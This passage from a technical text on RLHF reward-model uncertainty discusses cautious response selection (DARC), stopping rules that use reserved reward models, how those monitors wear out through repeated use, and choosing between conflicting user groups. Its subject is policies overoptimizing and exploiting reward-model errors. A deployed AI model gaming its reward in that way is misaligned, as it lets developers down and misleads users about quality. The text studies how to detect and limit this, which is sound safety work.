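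One version, DARC-τ, excludes responses whose premium exceeds a limit τ and picks the one with the highest effective reward from the rest. If every response exceeds the limit, DARC-τ considers them all again, so it can still pick a response above the limit. A developer who needs a firm limit would have to refer such cases or use the reference policy's response, which may be bad. Another version, DARC-ε, picks the least disputed response among those whose effective reward is close to the highest.

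The table gives average human ratings on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

| Method | Mean rating | Spread among raters | Mean for the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

The mean rating rose under the cautious rule, though caution might have been expected to lower it. Perhaps the ordinary rule was choosing overrated responses. The gain from DARC-ε was about 0.1 points on the least disputed fifth of prompts and 1.0 on the most disputed fifth.

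Developers rarely have several human ratings for each new response, so Zou and colleagues also measure how much a reward model's score changes when they reword the response. Using 16 rewordings adds about 3% to the response time. The 100 prompts with the largest score changes included 64 of the 100 on which people disagreed most, so sending only those prompts for human review would have missed the other 36.

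### Stopping a training run

Decisions about a whole training run need reward models that are not used in that run. Before training starts, the developer should set aside several of these *reserved* models, built from different preference data and base models so that they are less likely to share the errors of the reward model used in training.

At each checkpoint, the developer samples responses from the current policy and scores them with every reserved model. Let G(t) be the amount by which a reserved model's average score at checkpoint t exceeds its average for the reference policy. Since the developer could go back to any saved checkpoint, the regret of keeping the current one is

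highest G(s) over all checkpoints s up to t − G(t).

If a reserved model's gains at successive checkpoints are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the regret at the last checkpoint is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The highest of several noisy gains tends to be an overestimate, so the developer should rescore the best checkpoint on fresh responses before acting. If G falls from the start, the two reward models may have had different preferences all along.

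The developer calculates this regret separately for each level of stakes and compares it with a limit. The developer sets the limit before training, because people may be tempted to relax it once they see the score rising. The limits below are illustrative and are measured in standard deviations of the reserved model's scores.

| Stakes | Limit | Action above the limit | Responses needed per checkpoint |
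|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.5 | Record the result and continue | 31 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | Return to the best checkpoint and raise β | 190 |
| Serious | 0.05 | Pause, use the reference policy and have people label the disputed responses | 3,100 |

The last column gives the number of independent responses needed for a fall of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Strict limits therefore require scoring far more responses, and for serious cases the developer may first have to search for enough suitable prompts. After acting, the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels and measures the regret again before resuming.

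*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule, which stops a run after its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations, the rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimized runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimized runs.

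The simulation favoured the rule because quality always peaked and then fell in overoptimized runs, but kept improving in healthy ones. If true quality instead levels off and the measurement errors are independent, ten evaluations have a 77% chance of containing two falls in a row. Overoptimized runs were also common in the simulation. If only 5% of runs were overoptimized, the same error rates would make about 22% of stops mistaken.

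In a real run, the fall can be small. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 3 points below its peak, while the training reward averaged 98.0%. If scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 30 points, two separate samples of 400 prompts would differ by about 2 points by chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint would reduce this noise. The fall was clearer in the science run, where the score peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%.

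### How reserved models wear out

Every time a developer uses a reserved model to choose a checkpoint or adjust β, the choice favours policies that the model overrates. The reserved model gradually becomes part of the optimization, even though no policy trains on its scores directly.

A simple argument limits the damage. If the developer sees only whether each check passed or failed, k checks can lead to at most 2^k different final policies. Suppose the reserved model's errors in judging these policies average zero, have variance v and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. By the same argument as for best-of-n, the expected overstatement for the chosen policy is at most

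√(2v · k · log 2).

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.37 after 10 pass-or-fail checks and 0.74 after 40. Scoring more responses doesn't remove this error, because it includes the model's own mistaken preferences. Full scores reveal more than a pass or a fail, so the limit doesn't apply when they are visible, and the model can become unreliable after fewer checks.

The developer should therefore record how many decisions each reserved model has influenced, replace heavily used ones and keep at least one for a single final check. New labels can cause a similar problem. If the training model and the reserved models all learn from the same new labels, their errors become more alike and their agreement means less. Keeping some labels only for the reserved models helps prevent this.

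### What tight limits cost

A policy that never changes cannot do worse than the reference policy, so avoiding losses cannot be the only goal. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with three responses, one with a very uncertain reward. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than the reference policy in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for policies that accounted for it. Their general theorem also supports accounting for uncertainty, but under a limit that keeps the cautious method at least as close to the reference policy as the ordinary one. Part of the protection may therefore come from changing less, and the ordinary method can gain more when its reward estimates are accurate.

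Caution can also weaken the signal a policy learns from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward across the starting policy's responses to a prompt. Halving every score divides V by 4, which raises this minimum time by about 59%. Training methods that standardize scores within each group would undo the halving, but they cannot restore differences that a developer removed by dropping disputed samples.

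In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model, which lowered its variance to 0.11 without changing its rankings. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this model than with models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The inaccurate models' advantage can be temporary, because true quality may stop rising sooner or fall if training continues. A developer could reasonably allow more disagreement early in a run and tighten the limits later.

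Some disagreements may not need any action. Shang and colleagues found that wrong scores below the policy's average usually do little harm, so a stopping rule could give more weight to disagreements about responses that the training model scores above average. Responses below the average still matter if the developer is about to release the policy, because users may receive them.

They also tested whether a response that meets only one of two requirements should earn half the reward. When one requirement was much easier for the policy to meet, half credit could lead it to learn only that one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. When they were about equally easy, either reward tended to work well. A limit on disagreement alone cannot show which reward will train the policy better, so a short trial of each may be more informative than stopping.

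### When people want different things

So far, the value of asking has depended on one reward model being right. Suppose instead that r₁ and r₂ from the first example each correctly describe a different group of users. No expert can then say which model is right, and collecting more labels will only help us measure the difference between the groups more precisely.

Lail separates uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to natural variation by estimating how much a judge's prediction would improve with more labels. As the number of labels for each die rose from zero to ten, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated natural variation stayed near 0.86.

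Lail then used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Requesting labels where the judge's estimated ignorance was greatest removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when requesting them where total uncertainty was greatest. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the more elaborate method. Small samples are also weak evidence of a real split. If ten people divide five to five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

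Once a split is clear, someone has to decide whose preferences count. The table shows the decision each rule would produce if 80% of users belonged to the group r₁ describes.

| Rule | Choice | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | A for everyone | The smaller group gets a response it scores at 0 |
| Majority vote | A for everyone | It ignores how much each group stands to lose |
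| Best result for the worse-off group | B for everyone | A small group can decide for all users |
| A different response for each group | A for the larger group, B for the smaller | The developer must know which group a user belongs to |
| A rule set by an accountable body | Depends on the body | People may dispute its authority |

Another problem with averaging is that it assumes a point means the same for both groups. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger score gaps and so more influence, even if its members don't care more about the result. Protecting the worse-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. Zou and colleagues point out that training methods that protect minority groups also need to know how the population divides. The choice of groups can change the result.

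In the example, personalized responses would have the highest average, 9 points compared with 8 for giving everyone A. They work best when the choice affects only the user, as with tone or length. If a user asks for help that could injure someone else, that person's interests count too, and matching the user's preferences doesn't settle the conflict.

Choosing the least disputed response, as DARC-ε does, is also a decision about values. It protects people who would strongly dislike the alternative, but may deny others a response they would value highly. Refusing to answer favours those who object to answering. A developer should therefore state the chosen rule openly and let the people it affects challenge it. After that, labels become useful again because they show what each group wants and how large it is.
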